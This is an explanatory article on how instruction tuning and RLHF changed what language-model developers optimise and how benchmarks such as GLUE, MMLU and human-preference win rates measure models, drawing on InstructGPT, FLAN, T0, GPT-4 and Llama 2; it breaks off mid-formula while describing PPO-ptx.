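# How instruction tuning and RLHF changed what language model developers optimise and what benchmarks measure

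## What are instruction tuning and RLHF, and what did developers optimise before them?

Instruction tuning and reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) are two ways to further train a language model that has already learned to predict text. In instruction tuning, developers give the model instructions paired with good responses and train it to produce similar responses. In RLHF, people compare answers, a second model learns to predict which answers people prefer, and developers train the first model to write answers that the second scores highly. OpenAI combined the two methods in InstructGPT, which it described in March 2022, and used nearly the same methods for ChatGPT later that year.

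Developers call a model trained only to predict text a base model, and they call all later training post-training. Post-training now includes other stages, such as reinforcement learning on answers that a program can check, but developers' aims first changed with instruction tuning and RLHF. Before then, they wanted models to predict text well and measured them with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with fixed scoring rules.

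### Predicting the next token

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The first and usually longest stage of training, pretraining, runs through an enormous amount of text, mostly from the web, and adjusts the model's parameters (its internal numbers) so that the token that really came next gets a higher probability. For a text of $T$ tokens, $x_1$ to $x_T$, training tries to make this quantity, the loss, as small as possible:

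$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters and $p_\theta$ for the probability the model assigns to token $x_t$ given the tokens before it. The true next token adds 0.69 to the sum if the model assigned it a probability of 0.5, and 4.61 if the probability was 0.01.

Reducing the loss was sensible, even though nothing in its formula refers to a user, a question or the truth of a statement. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), the paper that introduced OpenAI's GPT-3, cited evidence that the loss falls smoothly as models grow and correlates well with performance on many tasks.

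The formula does not produce an assistant. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, shows this with the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Meta's base model, Llama 3.1 405B Base, continued with "George W. Bush, the governor of Florida in 2006 was Jeb Bush", then moved on to John McCain, an executive order about faith-based organisations, a treaty on plant breeders' rights and a note on the calendar for 2009. Tülu 3 405B, which the Allen Institute for AI made by post-training a Llama 3.1 model, replied "George W. Bush was the president of the United States in 2006", added the dates of his two terms and stopped.

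Both outputs contain the right name, so the base model had learned the fact. Its output reads like part of a web page of dated trivia, where the prompt could plausibly appear. In another of Lambert's examples, a base model given "What is the capital of France?" may continue with the same question about Germany and then Italy instead of answering, because a list of questions is also plausible text.

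### Leaderboards and few-shot tests

For most of this period, researchers usually fine-tuned a pretrained model, which meant training it further on thousands to hundreds of thousands of labelled examples of one task, and then tested it on that task. Nobody expected a base model to answer questions directly, without this extra training. A benchmark score therefore measured the pretrained model and its fine-tuning together.

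The best-known benchmark was GLUE (General Language Understanding Evaluation), for which Wang, Singh and colleagues (2018) assembled nine English tasks from existing datasets. In one task, systems judge whether a sentence is grammatical. In another, they judge whether a film review is positive or negative, and in several, whether one sentence follows from another. Entrants ran their systems on the test questions, uploaded the outputs to a website and received a score for each task. The organisers kept the answers private for four of the datasets. A public leaderboard ranked systems by the simple average of their task scores.

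Scores on GLUE rose quickly. OpenAI's first GPT model reached 72.8 and Google's BERT 80.2, and by July 2019 the best system scored 88.4, above the 87.1 that researchers had estimated for people without special training. Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues (2019) reported these figures in *SuperGLUE*, along with a reason to distrust them. Models were still far below people on a separate set of hand-picked sentence pairs that came with GLUE and tested details such as negation and quantifiers. They reached only 0.42 on this set, where people had averaged 0.80 and uninformed guessing gives about 0.

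SuperGLUE replaced GLUE with eight harder tasks, again averaged into a single score. In one item, the system is given the sentence "My body cast a shadow over the grass" and must choose whether the cause was that the sun was rising or that the grass was cut. The organisers accepted only tasks that a program could score in close agreement with human judgement, which excluded some tasks that require a system to write text. About a year later, the best scores were again close to human level. *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021), a critique of such tests, describes how GLUE and SuperGLUE had become a general marker of the field's progress. It objects that their framing encourages readers to mistake success on a few particular tasks for progress towards language understanding as a whole.

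GPT-3 changed how researchers ran the tests. Brown and colleagues kept the model's parameters fixed and put the task in the prompt. A zero-shot prompt contains only an instruction, while a few-shot prompt also contains worked examples, typically between 10 and 100 in their experiments, followed by a new case for the model to complete. Researchers could now run dozens of tests on one base model without training it for any of them.

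*Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced a benchmark for such models, now known as MMLU. It has 15,908 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law, which students collected from free online sources. The prompt names the subject, gives up to five solved examples, adds the new question and ends with "Answer:". The tester compares the probabilities the model gives to A, B, C and D as the next token and counts the most probable letter as its choice, so the model does not have to write a reply. The largest GPT-3 model scored 43.9%, compared with 25% for guessing and 34.5% for untrained crowd workers. The researchers estimated expert-level performance at roughly 90%.

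Hendrycks and colleagues meant the test to measure what a model had learned in pretraining, so they scored models only in zero-shot and few-shot settings. They chose multiple choice because free-form text is hard to grade and has no standard metric. One of their results hinted that the score might not reflect knowledge alone. UnifiedQA, an 11-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on other question-answering datasets, scored 48.9% and beat a GPT-3 model sixteen times its size. The two models also differ in design, so the gap doesn't isolate the effect of the extra training.

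### Instruction tuning and its two kinds of data

Up to 2021, then, developers pushed down the loss on web text and competed on tasks with short answers that a program could mark. InstructGPT's recipe, which became the standard one, adds three steps after pretraining. The first is instruction tuning. Its loss has the same form as before, except that it counts only the response:

$$L_{\text{IT}}(\theta) = -\sum_{t} \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

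Here $x$ is the instruction and $y_1, y_2, \ldots$ are the tokens of the response. Developers leave the instruction's tokens out of the sum, so the model learns to produce answers rather than predict what users will type. The objective is almost the same as in pretraining, and the result depends almost entirely on which instructions and responses the model is trained on. Developers have drawn these from two quite different sources.

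One source of instruction-tuning data is the academic datasets that benchmarks also come from. In *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021) took 62 public datasets and wrote ten templates for each to turn its examples into instructions. A sentence to translate becomes a request that begins "Please translate this sentence to French". Up to three of the ten templates reverse the task, for instance by asking for a film review instead of asking the model to classify one. For classification tasks, they also listed the permitted answers at the end of the prompt. They named the model trained on these examples FLAN.

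Sanh, Webson and colleagues (2021), in *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization*, did much the same at about the same time with a model called T0. They recruited 36 volunteers and collected 2,073 prompt templates for 177 datasets. In one template, the model reads two sentences and answers yes, maybe or no to whether the second is true if the first is. Both groups tested their models on types of task excluded from training, to see whether practice in following some instructions carried over to others.

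The other source is people who want something done. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, the InstructGPT paper, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) used prompts that customers had typed into OpenAI's online interface and prompts from a team of about 40 contractors. The contractors had to write the earliest prompts because customers seldom sent plain instructions to GPT-3, which was not good at following them. Contractors then wrote the response they thought the model should give to each prompt. The training set for this step held about 13,000 prompts.

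Customers' prompts and academic datasets contain different kinds of tasks. In a sample of customers' prompts that contractors sorted by type, open-ended generation and brainstorming made up about 57%, while classification and question answering made up about 18%. An illustrative request is "List five ideas for how to regain enthusiasm for my career", which has no answer key. Ouyang and colleagues observe that academic datasets are weighted towards classification and question answering, because researchers built them around tasks that a program can score. Two models may both count as instruction-tuned even if one was trained on benchmark-style tasks and the other on customers' requests, so a comparison of their benchmark scores has to account for that difference.

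### Fitting a reward model to comparisons

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang et al., 2020), an OpenAI project that was the forerunner of InstructGPT, notes that training a model to imitate human text with a likelihood loss does not distinguish important errors, such as made-up facts, from trivial ones, such as the choice between two synonyms. Better data does not remove this weakness. The loss also pushes the model to imitate every human example, including the poor ones.

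In *Post-training*, a lecture for Stanford University's course on language processing, Yang compares two summaries of a news report about a small earthquake near San Francisco. One mentions minor property damage and no injuries. The other gives the right magnitude but reports massive damage. "Massive" is one wrong token among many right ones, but it makes the summary false, and a person who compares the two will see that at once.

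The second step of the recipe uses such comparisons. Researchers first tried this on simulated robots and Atari games. Ziegler and colleagues (2019) applied it to language models in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, asking people to pick the best of four outputs. Developers ask for comparisons rather than marks out of ten because marks are unreliable. In Yang's illustration, the false summary might get 4.1, 6.6 or 3.2, depending on who marks it. People find it easier to say which of two answers is better.

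From these choices developers train a reward model. It is usually a copy of the instruction-tuned model with its last layer replaced, so that it reads a prompt and a response and puts out one number, the reward. The link between rewards and choices is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from the statistics of paired comparisons. It gives the probability that a person prefers answer $y_w$ to answer $y_l$ for prompt $x$:

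$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \frac{e^{r_\phi(x, y_w)}}{e^{r_\phi(x, y_w)} + e^{r_\phi(x, y_l)}} = \sigma\big(r_\phi(x, y_w) - r_\phi(x, y_l)\big)$$

In this formula $r_\phi(x, y)$ is the reward for response $y$, $\phi$ stands for the reward model's parameters, and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The subscripts $w$ and $l$ mark the winner and the loser of a comparison. Training looks for the $\phi$ that makes the choices people really made as probable as possible, which amounts to minimising the average, over all comparisons, of

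$$-\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x, y_w) - r_\phi(x, y_l)\big)$$

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the reward model gives the accurate earthquake summary 1.5 and the false one 0.5. The difference is 1, and $\sigma(1)$ is 0.73, so the formula predicts that 73% of people would pick the accurate summary. The loss is 0.31 if the contractor picked the accurate summary and 1.31 if the contractor picked the false one. In the second case, training will move the two rewards closer together and may reverse their order. Rewards of 101.5 and 100.5 would give the same prediction, because only the difference between rewards matters. Ouyang and colleagues shifted the scale so that the contractors' own responses had an average reward of zero.

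The formula assumes that a single number can represent how good an answer is. It cannot fit circular preferences, such as A over B, B over C and C over A, and Lambert calls it only a useful approximation that often works well. The data are also noisy. For InstructGPT, contractors ranked four to nine responses to each of about 33,000 prompts, which gives 6 to 36 pairs per prompt. Any two contractors agreed on about 73% of comparisons. In a separate check, reward models predicted the choices of the contractors whose rankings they were trained on 72% of the time, and those of other contractors 70% of the time. By that measure, a reward model is a fairly good substitute for another contractor, but it inherits the disagreements in its training data.

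### Training against the reward model

In the third step, the language model writes a complete response to a sampled prompt and the reward model scores it, with no human writing or ranking. A reinforcement learning algorithm then adjusts the language model to make high-scoring responses more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. For InstructGPT, this step used about 31,000 customer prompts and proximal policy optimisation (PPO), an algorithm that limits how much the model can change in one update. Instruction tuning trains the model to reproduce a given response token by token, whereas this step scores the response as a whole. The model can also learn from responses it should avoid.

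Left to itself, this process would chase the reward model's mistakes. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives that as the reason why RLHF normally includes a penalty for moving away from the starting point. The full objective is

$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D,\; y \sim p_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\left[\, r_\phi(x, y) - \beta \log \frac{p_\theta(y \mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} \,\right]$$

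The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ means an average over prompts $x$ from a collection $D$ and responses $y$ that the model in training writes. That model gives a response the probability $p_\theta(y \mid x)$, and a frozen copy of the starting model, usually the instruction-tuned one, gives it the probability $p_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$. Developers set $\beta$, and a larger value keeps the trained model closer to that copy. The average of the logarithm over responses is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another.

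In the same invented example, suppose the model starts producing a strange style of summary that the reward model scores at 2.0, and its probability rises to 1,000 times what the starting model gave it. The natural logarithm of 1,000 is about 6.9, so with $\beta$ at 0.1 the penalty is 0.69 and the net score is 1.31. The accurate summary scores higher, at 1.5, because its probability has not changed and it incurs no penalty. With $\beta$ at 0.01, the penalty on the strange summary is only 0.07, and its net score of 1.93 is the higher one. The penalty is the same whether the strange style is a real improvement or scores well because of a fault in the reward model, so choosing $\beta$ means deciding how far to trust the reward model on text unlike its training data.

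Stiennon and colleagues gave two reasons for the penalty. It keeps the model's answers varied, since a model trained only to maximise reward might settle on a single kind of response, and it keeps those answers similar to the ones the reward model saw in training. For their final models, Ouyang and colleagues also added a term that continues to raise the probability of ordinary pretraining text during RLHF, so the new objective still included part of the old one.

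Researchers introduced direct preference optimisation in 2023 for the same kind of goal as RLHF. It trains the language model directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, without a separate reward model or a reinforcement learning stage.

### What each objective rewards

| Training stage | What the model learns from | What improves its score |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Text, mostly from the web | Giving high probability to whatever came next |
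| Instruction tuning | Instructions with good responses | Giving high probability to the response in the dataset |
| RLHF | Its own responses and a reward model | Writing what people would probably prefer, without drifting far from the starting model |

In the earthquake report example, pretraining favours whatever tends to follow such a report on the web, which may be an advertisement or the next story. Instruction tuning favours the exact summary that one person happened to write. RLHF favours any summary that raters are likely to prefer to an alternative, including one that no contractor would have thought to write.

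None of the three objectives measures accuracy directly. Pretraining favours true statements only to the extent that they are common in the text, instruction tuning only to the extent that the people who wrote the responses got things right, and RLHF only to the extent that the people comparing answers notice and object to errors. RLHF also optimises for the approval of particular people. Ouyang and colleagues wrote that their procedure fitted GPT-3 to the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly their contractors and their own researchers, and not to human values more broadly.

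## How did human feedback change what developers aimed at?

InstructGPT's developers judged a model by whether people preferred its answers, even when the older measure, prediction loss, got worse. When Ouyang and colleagues instruction-tuned GPT-3, its loss on responses held back from training began to rise after one pass through the training data, which is normally a sign to stop. They made 16 passes anyway, because with more training people liked the answers better and the reward model scored them higher. They also used the reward model's score, rather than the loss, to decide which version to keep.

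### How the InstructGPT study measured preference

The study covered GPT-3 models with 1.3 billion, 6 billion and 175 billion parameters. Customers wrote 11% of the prompts used for instruction tuning, 80% of those used for the reward model and 100% of those used for reinforcement learning. They had typed these prompts into the Playground, a web page for trying out OpenAI's models, where a notice warned them that OpenAI might train on what they entered.

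The researchers set aside 3,196 test prompts from customers who had contributed nothing to the training data. Contractors read several models' answers to each prompt, rated each answer from 1 to 7 and then ranked them. The main result was a win rate, the share of paired comparisons in which the judge prefers one model's answer to another's. Most of the published win rates use the same baseline, the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 after instruction tuning alone, which performed near the middle of the models tested.

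Contractors worked from written instructions that put helpfulness to the user first during training, but ranked truthfulness and harmlessness above it for most tasks in the final evaluations. The suggested question for borderline cases was "which output would you rather receive from a customer assistant". Contractors had no set of correct answers to check against, so they had to infer from the prompt alone what an unknown customer wanted. The researchers acknowledge that these guesses may have differed from what the customer meant.

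By this measure, training mattered more than size. Contractors preferred the answers of the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger. They preferred the answers of the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to GPT-3's in 85% of comparisons, where 50% would mean the two were equally good.

Some of that lead came about because GPT-3 tended to continue a prompt instead of answering it. In Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022), Jan Leike, one of the project's leaders, said that GPT-3, when asked to explain the Moon landing to a six-year-old, might produce explanations of gravity, relativity and the Big Bang. InstructGPT replied that people went to the Moon, took pictures and sent them back for everyone to see.

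A good few-shot prompt can make GPT-3 better at following instructions without any training, but not as good as InstructGPT. Two of the InstructGPT researchers spent an hour each writing prompts for this, and they used the one the reward model scored highest. InstructGPT's win rate fell from 85% against GPT-3 without the prompt to 71% against GPT-3 with it.

The design favoured InstructGPT in two ways, and Ouyang and colleagues checked both. Customers had written the test prompts for early versions of InstructGPT, so the prompts might not have suited GPT-3. The researchers repeated the comparison on prompts that customers had sent to GPT-3 itself, such as an unfinished list of baby names, and the results barely changed. The judges were also largely the people whose choices had trained the model. Contractors who had produced no training data preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate.

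For the largest model, the reinforcement learning stage took 60 petaflop/s-days of computation, compared with 3,640 for pretraining GPT-3. One petaflop/s-day is a day of computing at $10^{15}$ operations per second. The researchers concluded that, at least for their customers' requests, spending more on this kind of training was a better investment than building a larger model. A developer who looked only at prediction loss would have had no reason to conclude this.

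### Why benchmark tasks were poor practice for customers' requests

InstructGPT's win over GPT-3 does not show that human feedback was necessary. GPT-3 had not been trained to follow instructions, and the FLAN and T0 projects had already shown how to turn academic datasets into thousands of instructions. Customers might have liked a model tuned on those instructions as much as they liked InstructGPT.

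Ouyang and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on each collection, with about a million examples from each. They kept the version of each model that scored highest on their reward model, which gave both a fair chance of pleasing the contractors. The resulting models did better than plain GPT-3 and about as well as GPT-3 with the researchers' best prompt. Against the common opponent, however, the win rates were 29.8% for the FLAN model, 26.8% for the T0 model and 73.4% for InstructGPT. In direct comparisons, InstructGPT beat the FLAN model 78% of the time and the T0 model 79%.

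The common opponent was also a 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 with instruction tuning and no reinforcement learning, but it was trained on only about 13,000 prompts with responses written by contractors. It still beat the FLAN and T0 models, which were trained on far more examples, so their lack of reinforcement learning cannot explain why they did badly. The difference lay in what the examples contained. More examples of the same kind would not have helped the FLAN model much, since its reward had levelled off after about 400,000.

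This table gives the full breakdown of customers' prompts by use and shows what the academic collections lacked. Its examples are shortened versions of prompts that the researchers wrote to resemble real ones.

| Use | Share of prompts | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Open-ended generation | 45.6% | Write an advert for a product, aimed at parents on Facebook |
| Open question answering | 12.4% | Who built the Statue of Liberty? |
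| Brainstorming | 11.2% | Suggest ten science fiction books to read next |
| Chat | 8.4% | Continue a conversation as a sarcastic chatbot |
| Rewriting | 6.6% | Make a very formal text more light-hearted |
| Summarisation | 4.2% | Summarise a text for a seven-year-old |
| Classification | 3.5% | Rate how sarcastic a text is from 1 to 10 |
| Closed question answering | 2.6% | What is the moral of this story? |
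| Extraction | 1.9% | List the place names in a news article |
| Other | 3.5% | Continue an unfinished sentence |

In customers' requests, generation and brainstorming outnumbered classification and question answering, the main tasks in academic datasets, by about three to one. No program at the time could reliably grade an advert. Customers also attached conditions to their requests, and about a quarter of the prompts used to train the reward model contained an explicit constraint, such as a limit on length.

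The researchers' other explanation was variety. Public datasets seldom contain the range of inputs that real users produce, and rewording the same dataset ten ways, as the FLAN project did, adds to the number of examples without adding much that is new. They summed up the finding in a heading: "Public NLP datasets are not reflective of how our language models are used." (NLP is natural language processing, the field that studies how computers handle language.)

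The word "our" matters in that sentence because the test prompts came from the same source as InstructGPT's training prompts. This gave InstructGPT an advantage, much as FLAN would have one on a benchmark of classification tasks. The prompts also came from people experimenting in the Playground, and the researchers left out requests from finished products that customers had built on the models. The experiment shows that training on benchmark-style tasks carried over poorly to this set of requests, but not that such training is useless. The researchers themselves thought that the most broadly capable model would be trained on both kinds of data.

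### Whose preferences the model learned

When human preference replaces the answer key, the measurement depends partly on which humans are chosen. Ouyang and colleagues report that OpenAI hired a small group of contractors for InstructGPT through Upwork and Scale AI, which supply freelance and data-labelling work. It screened them partly on how often they agreed with its researchers when comparing answers, with a rough threshold of 75%. The researchers then wrote the instructions and settled doubtful cases in a shared chat room, so their own views entered the data at several stages.

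Of the nineteen contractors who answered a voluntary survey, about half described themselves as Southeast Asian, and roughly three-quarters were under 35. Twenty-two percent were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American. To limit costs, usually only one contractor judged each comparison, so the data seldom recorded whether others would have disagreed. Customers were also an unusual group, because for most of the project OpenAI admitted them from a waiting list that had started with its own employees' contacts.

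The separate group of contractors mentioned above had not gone through the screening and still preferred InstructGPT, so selecting contractors for agreement with OpenAI does not explain the main result. Their agreement suggests that the model had learned more than the tastes of 40 individuals. However, they came from the same two suppliers and did the same paid work from similar instructions, and the study could not show whether a wider public would agree. The researchers did not think any one system could satisfy everyone's preferences at once.

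### Preference results enter the model reports

OpenAI acted on the preference results before it published the study. By late January 2022, Axios reported, InstructGPT was the default model in OpenAI's API, the service through which programmers use its models. InstructGPT had replaced GPT-3 as the default despite doing worse on some public datasets. In November, OpenAI released ChatGPT, which it had trained in nearly the same way. ChatGPT brought the approach to people who had never used a language model and had no interest in benchmark scores such as those on SuperGLUE.

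Other developers took longer to follow. Lambert, who built an RLHF team soon after ChatGPT's release, recalls that many companies doubted they needed RLHF and that "instruction tuning is enough for alignment" was a common phrase. In early 2023, small groups fine-tuned Meta's first Llama model on modest sets of instructions to imitate ChatGPT, and judged the results by their own impressions and human evaluation. By late 2023, he says, releasing a good model required some form of training on preferences.

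Reports on major models in 2023 gave human preference results alongside the older benchmark scores. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gives GPT-4 a score of 86.4% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, compared with 70.0% for the earlier GPT-3.5. It also reports a preference test on 5,214 prompts that users had sent to ChatGPT or to OpenAI's service for programmers. Human judges saw one answer from each model, unlabelled and in random order, and chose the one closer to what the user would have wanted. They preferred GPT-4's answer on 70.2% of prompts. OpenAI had removed sensitive, very short and very common requests, so the sample did not fully represent what users typed.

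Meta's report on its next model relied more heavily on human preference. In *Llama 2*, Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023) compared their largest chat model with the March 2023 version of ChatGPT on about 4,000 prompts, with three human raters for each prompt. Llama 2-Chat won 36% of the comparisons, tied 31.5% and lost 32.5%. Based on such human evaluations, they suggested that the Llama 2 chat models might be a suitable substitute for closed models such as ChatGPT.

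Touvron and colleagues' benchmark results would have supported a more cautious claim than "on par with ChatGPT". Before any chat training, the largest Llama 2 model scored 68.9% on MMLU, close to GPT-3.5's 70.0%. On HumanEval, a set of short Python programming problems, it scored 29.9% against GPT-3.5's 48.1%. The preference test could not have revealed a weakness in programming because, as Touvron and colleagues point out, its prompts included no coding or reasoning tasks. The raters also agreed least when two models were close, as Llama 2-Chat and ChatGPT were. "On par with ChatGPT" fairly described how people judged the answers to the test's 4,000 prompts, but a programmer choosing between the two models would also have needed the HumanEval score.

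By then, developers were using preference to steer development as well as publishing it as a result. Meta trained Llama 2-Chat through five rounds of RLHF. In each round, the team compared candidate versions by their reward-model scores, which were quick and cheap to obtain, and then asked people to check the major versions. Because Meta's reward model might favour its own chat model, the team also had GPT-4 choose between Llama 2-Chat's answers and ChatGPT's. Llama 2-Chat's lead was smaller when GPT-4 judged, but its win rate stayed above 60%.

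### Why benchmarks stayed

The same reports show that developers still cared about tests. The abstract of OpenAI's GPT-4 report mentions academic benchmarks and a simulated bar exam on which GPT-4 scored around the top 10% of test takers. It omits the preference result, which takes up one short paragraph in the body.

OpenAI also used tests to plan its work. Before GPT-4 had finished training, OpenAI's researchers recorded predictions of how well it would do on groups of HumanEval problems, based on models trained with at most a thousandth of the computation. Most of the predictions were close. OpenAI also disclosed that GPT-4's pretraining data included part of the training set for GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school mathematics problems. This broke no rule, because the training set is separate from the test questions, but it suggests that OpenAI cared about the score.

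Both companies ran MMLU and most other standard tests on the base model and collected preferences on the model after RLHF. The 86.4% MMLU score and the 70.2% preference rate in the GPT-4 report therefore come from two different models, and ChatGPT's users never used the base model. OpenAI did, however, run the exams on the model after RLHF.

Developers had practical reasons to keep both win rates and benchmark scores. A win rate depends on the opponent, the prompts and the judges. GPT-4's 70.2% against GPT-3.5 and Llama 2-Chat's 36% against ChatGPT come from different prompts, and only Meta reported ties separately, so the two numbers don't give a reliable comparison of GPT-4 with Llama 2-Chat. On MMLU, GPT-4 scored 86.4% and Llama 2 scored 68.9%, which are easier to compare, although the way each laboratory ran the test complicates the comparison. Meta could copy GPT-4's MMLU score from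 OpenAI's report, but to compare answers it had to generate thousands of them from each rival model and pay people to read them. Public voting sites such as Arena later made preference results easier to compare across companies by putting many models before the same pool of voters.

Laboratories also continued to try to raise test scores. Lambert describes how they choose a few evaluations and improve successive versions of a model on them, a practice known as hillclimbing. Lambert names MMLU as one evaluation that laboratories focused on for a time. Outsiders cannot tell which tests a company has used this way and which it has held out to check the model, so a published score may be the result of a deliberate effort to raise it.

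In Lambert's account, developers of the first models after ChatGPT competed mainly on chat, often using GPT-4 as a judge because it was cheaper than human judges. They then found that post-training could improve many other skills, and they widened their tests to match. The Allen Institute for AI released the third generation of its Tülu models in autumn 2024. The Tülu evaluation suite covered knowledge, reasoning, mathematics, programming, instruction following and safety, and included MMLU, GSM8K and HumanEval. These benchmarks were now used to test post-trained models, so a developer who wanted a higher score could work on the post-training as well as the base model.

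## Does post-training raise or lower benchmark scores?

Post-training can raise or lower benchmark scores. It raised the scores of Google's FLAN on most tests in 2021, lowered InstructGPT's on several in 2022, and hardly changed GPT-4's average on a set of exams in 2023. These results conflict less than they seem to, because the models differed in size and training data, and researchers gave them different tests.

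Researchers call a loss of this kind an alignment tax, meaning performance that a model gives up on some tasks because developers trained it to behave as people want. Ouyang and colleagues worried about the tax for a practical reason. If such training makes a model worse at useful tasks, people have an incentive to use models that have not had it. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) defines the tax as a subtraction:

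$$\Delta_{\text{tax}} = \Phi(\theta_{\text{pre}}) - \Phi(\theta_{\text{safe}})$$

The loss in benchmark score is $\Phi(\theta_{\text{pre}}) - \Phi(\theta_{\text{safe}})$, where $\Phi$ is the score on a set of general benchmarks, $\theta_{\text{pre}}$ is the base model and $\theta_{\text{safe}}$ is the same model after post-training for safety. A negative value is a gain. The result depends on which benchmarks $\Phi$ includes. It also depends on the starting point, because some studies subtract from the base model's score and others from the score after instruction tuning.

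### Early gains from instruction tuning

Wei and colleagues made FLAN by tuning a 137-billion-parameter model on academic datasets rewritten as instructions. To keep the test tasks out of the tuning data, they sorted the datasets into twelve clusters by task type, such as translation or reading comprehension. For each test, they tuned a separate copy of the model without any datasets from that test's cluster, so a copy tested on whether one sentence follows from another had seen no examples of that task during tuning.

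FLAN beat the larger GPT-3 on 20 of 25 datasets when neither model had worked examples in the prompt. On ten datasets, FLAN without examples beat GPT-3 with them. These counts slightly overstate FLAN's performance, because they use whichever wording of the instruction did best on a separate set of questions. FLAN also did better than its own base model on most datasets, which is the fairer test of tuning.

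FLAN did not improve much on tasks that consist of finishing a sentence or paragraph, beating its base model on only three of seven. Wei and colleagues point out that these tasks already match what the model does in pretraining, so an instruction adds almost nothing.

To check whether the extra training examples alone could explain the gains, they also retrained the model on the same examples without instructions, and again with only the dataset's name in front of each example. Both versions did substantially worse on unseen tasks. The average score on unseen tasks kept rising as they expanded the training set from one task cluster to seven, although the sentiment analysis cluster contributed little.

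The gains depended on model size. Wei and colleagues repeated the experiment on models with 422 million, 2 billion, 8 billion, 68 billion and 137 billion parameters. Tuning improved the two largest models' performance on unseen tasks and made the other three worse. They suggest that learning the roughly 40 training tasks may have used up the small models' capacity, while the large models still had room to learn how to follow instructions in general.

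T0 complicates that explanation. It had 11 billion parameters, not many more than the 8-billion-parameter model that got worse. Yet *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization* reports that T0 outperformed the model it was trained from on all 11 held-out datasets. T0 matched or beat GPT-3, which was about 16 times larger, on nine of them. It also improved on 13 of 14 tasks from BIG-bench, a collection of difficult tests contributed by many researchers.

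T0's starting model had a different design from FLAN's and had learned partly by filling gaps in text. T0 also used a wider variety of prompts, written by volunteers. When T0 was trained on more prompts per dataset, its typical score on unseen tasks rose and depended less on how the question was worded. Either difference might explain why a fairly small model improved, so FLAN's results do not establish a minimum size for instruction tuning in general.

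In *Scaling Instruction-Finetuned Language Models*, Chung, Hou and colleagues at Google (2022) extended the FLAN approach to 1,836 tasks, tuning the 540-billion-parameter PaLM to produce Flan-PaLM. With five worked examples in the prompt, PaLM scored 69.3% on MMLU and Flan-PaLM scored 72.2%. Flan-PaLM reached 75.2% when it wrote out its reasoning several times and the researchers took its most common answer. About half of the six-point gain over PaLM therefore depended on this method of answering. OpenAI listed 75.2% as the previous best result when it published GPT-4's score. Most of the benefit of tuning came from the first 282 tasks, so the steady climb that Wei and colleagues saw with seven clusters did not continue indefinitely.

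### What RLHF cost InstructGPT

OpenAI trained InstructGPT on customers' requests instead of academic tasks, and Ouyang and colleagues measured how scores on the older benchmarks changed. The table shows their results for the 175-billion-parameter models on the four tests where they reported declines.

| Test | Prompt | GPT-3 | Instruction tuning only | RLHF | RLHF plus pretraining text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
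| SQuADv2 | Zero-shot | 64.3 | 57.7 | 43.7 | 59.9 |
| SQuADv2 | Few-shot | 69.8 | 65.9 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| DROP | Zero-shot | 27.5 | 15.8 | 13.1 | 15.2 |
| DROP | Few-shot | 35.3 | 35.9 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| HellaSwag | Zero-shot | 78.1 | 75.3 | 74.3 | 80.7 |
| HellaSwag | Few-shot | 79.1 | 74.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |
| French to English | Zero-shot | 38.9 | 36.9 | 24.2 | 34.3 |
| French to English | Few-shot | 39.9 | 35.1 | 26.6 | 36.8 |

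In SQuADv2 and DROP, the model answers questions about a passage. DROP's questions require some counting or comparison, such as finding the second-largest age group in a town. Both benchmarks use an F1 score, which measures how much the words in the model's answer overlap with those in a reference answer. In HellaSwag, the model picks which of four endings best continues a short description, and the score is the percentage of correct choices. The translation score, BLEU, measures how closely the model's wording matches a human translation.

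RLHF on its own lowered zero-shot scores by 20.6 points on SQuADv2 and 14.8 points on translation. A plausible reason is that more than 96% of the training data was in English and few customers asked questions about a supplied text, so the reward model had few chances to penalise a model for getting worse at either task.

Other scores rose, so the measured effect of RLHF depends on which benchmarks are run. On RTE, a yes-or-no test of whether a conclusion follows from a passage, RLHF raised zero-shot accuracy from 56.3% to 70.4%. On TruthfulQA, whose questions tempt models to repeat common misconceptions, the share of answers that were both true and informative rose from 25% to 75%.

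Some of the losses also depended on the prompt. On DROP, instruction tuning alone cut the zero-shot score from 27.5 to 15.8, but with worked examples in the prompt the tuned model did as well as GPT-3. It evidently could still answer the questions when the prompt showed the expected kind of answer. RLHF's losses on SQuADv2 and translation remained large with worked examples, so unfamiliarity with the format cannot explain all of them.

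### Mixing pretraining text back in

The last column of the table comes from a method that Ouyang and colleagues called PPO-ptx, which is the version of RLHF behind the finished InstructGPT models. It adds a second term to the RLHF objective:

$$\max_\theta \; J_{\text{RLHF}}(\theta) + \gamma \, \mathbb{E}_{z \sim D_{\text{pretrain}}}\left[\log p_\theta(z)\right]$$

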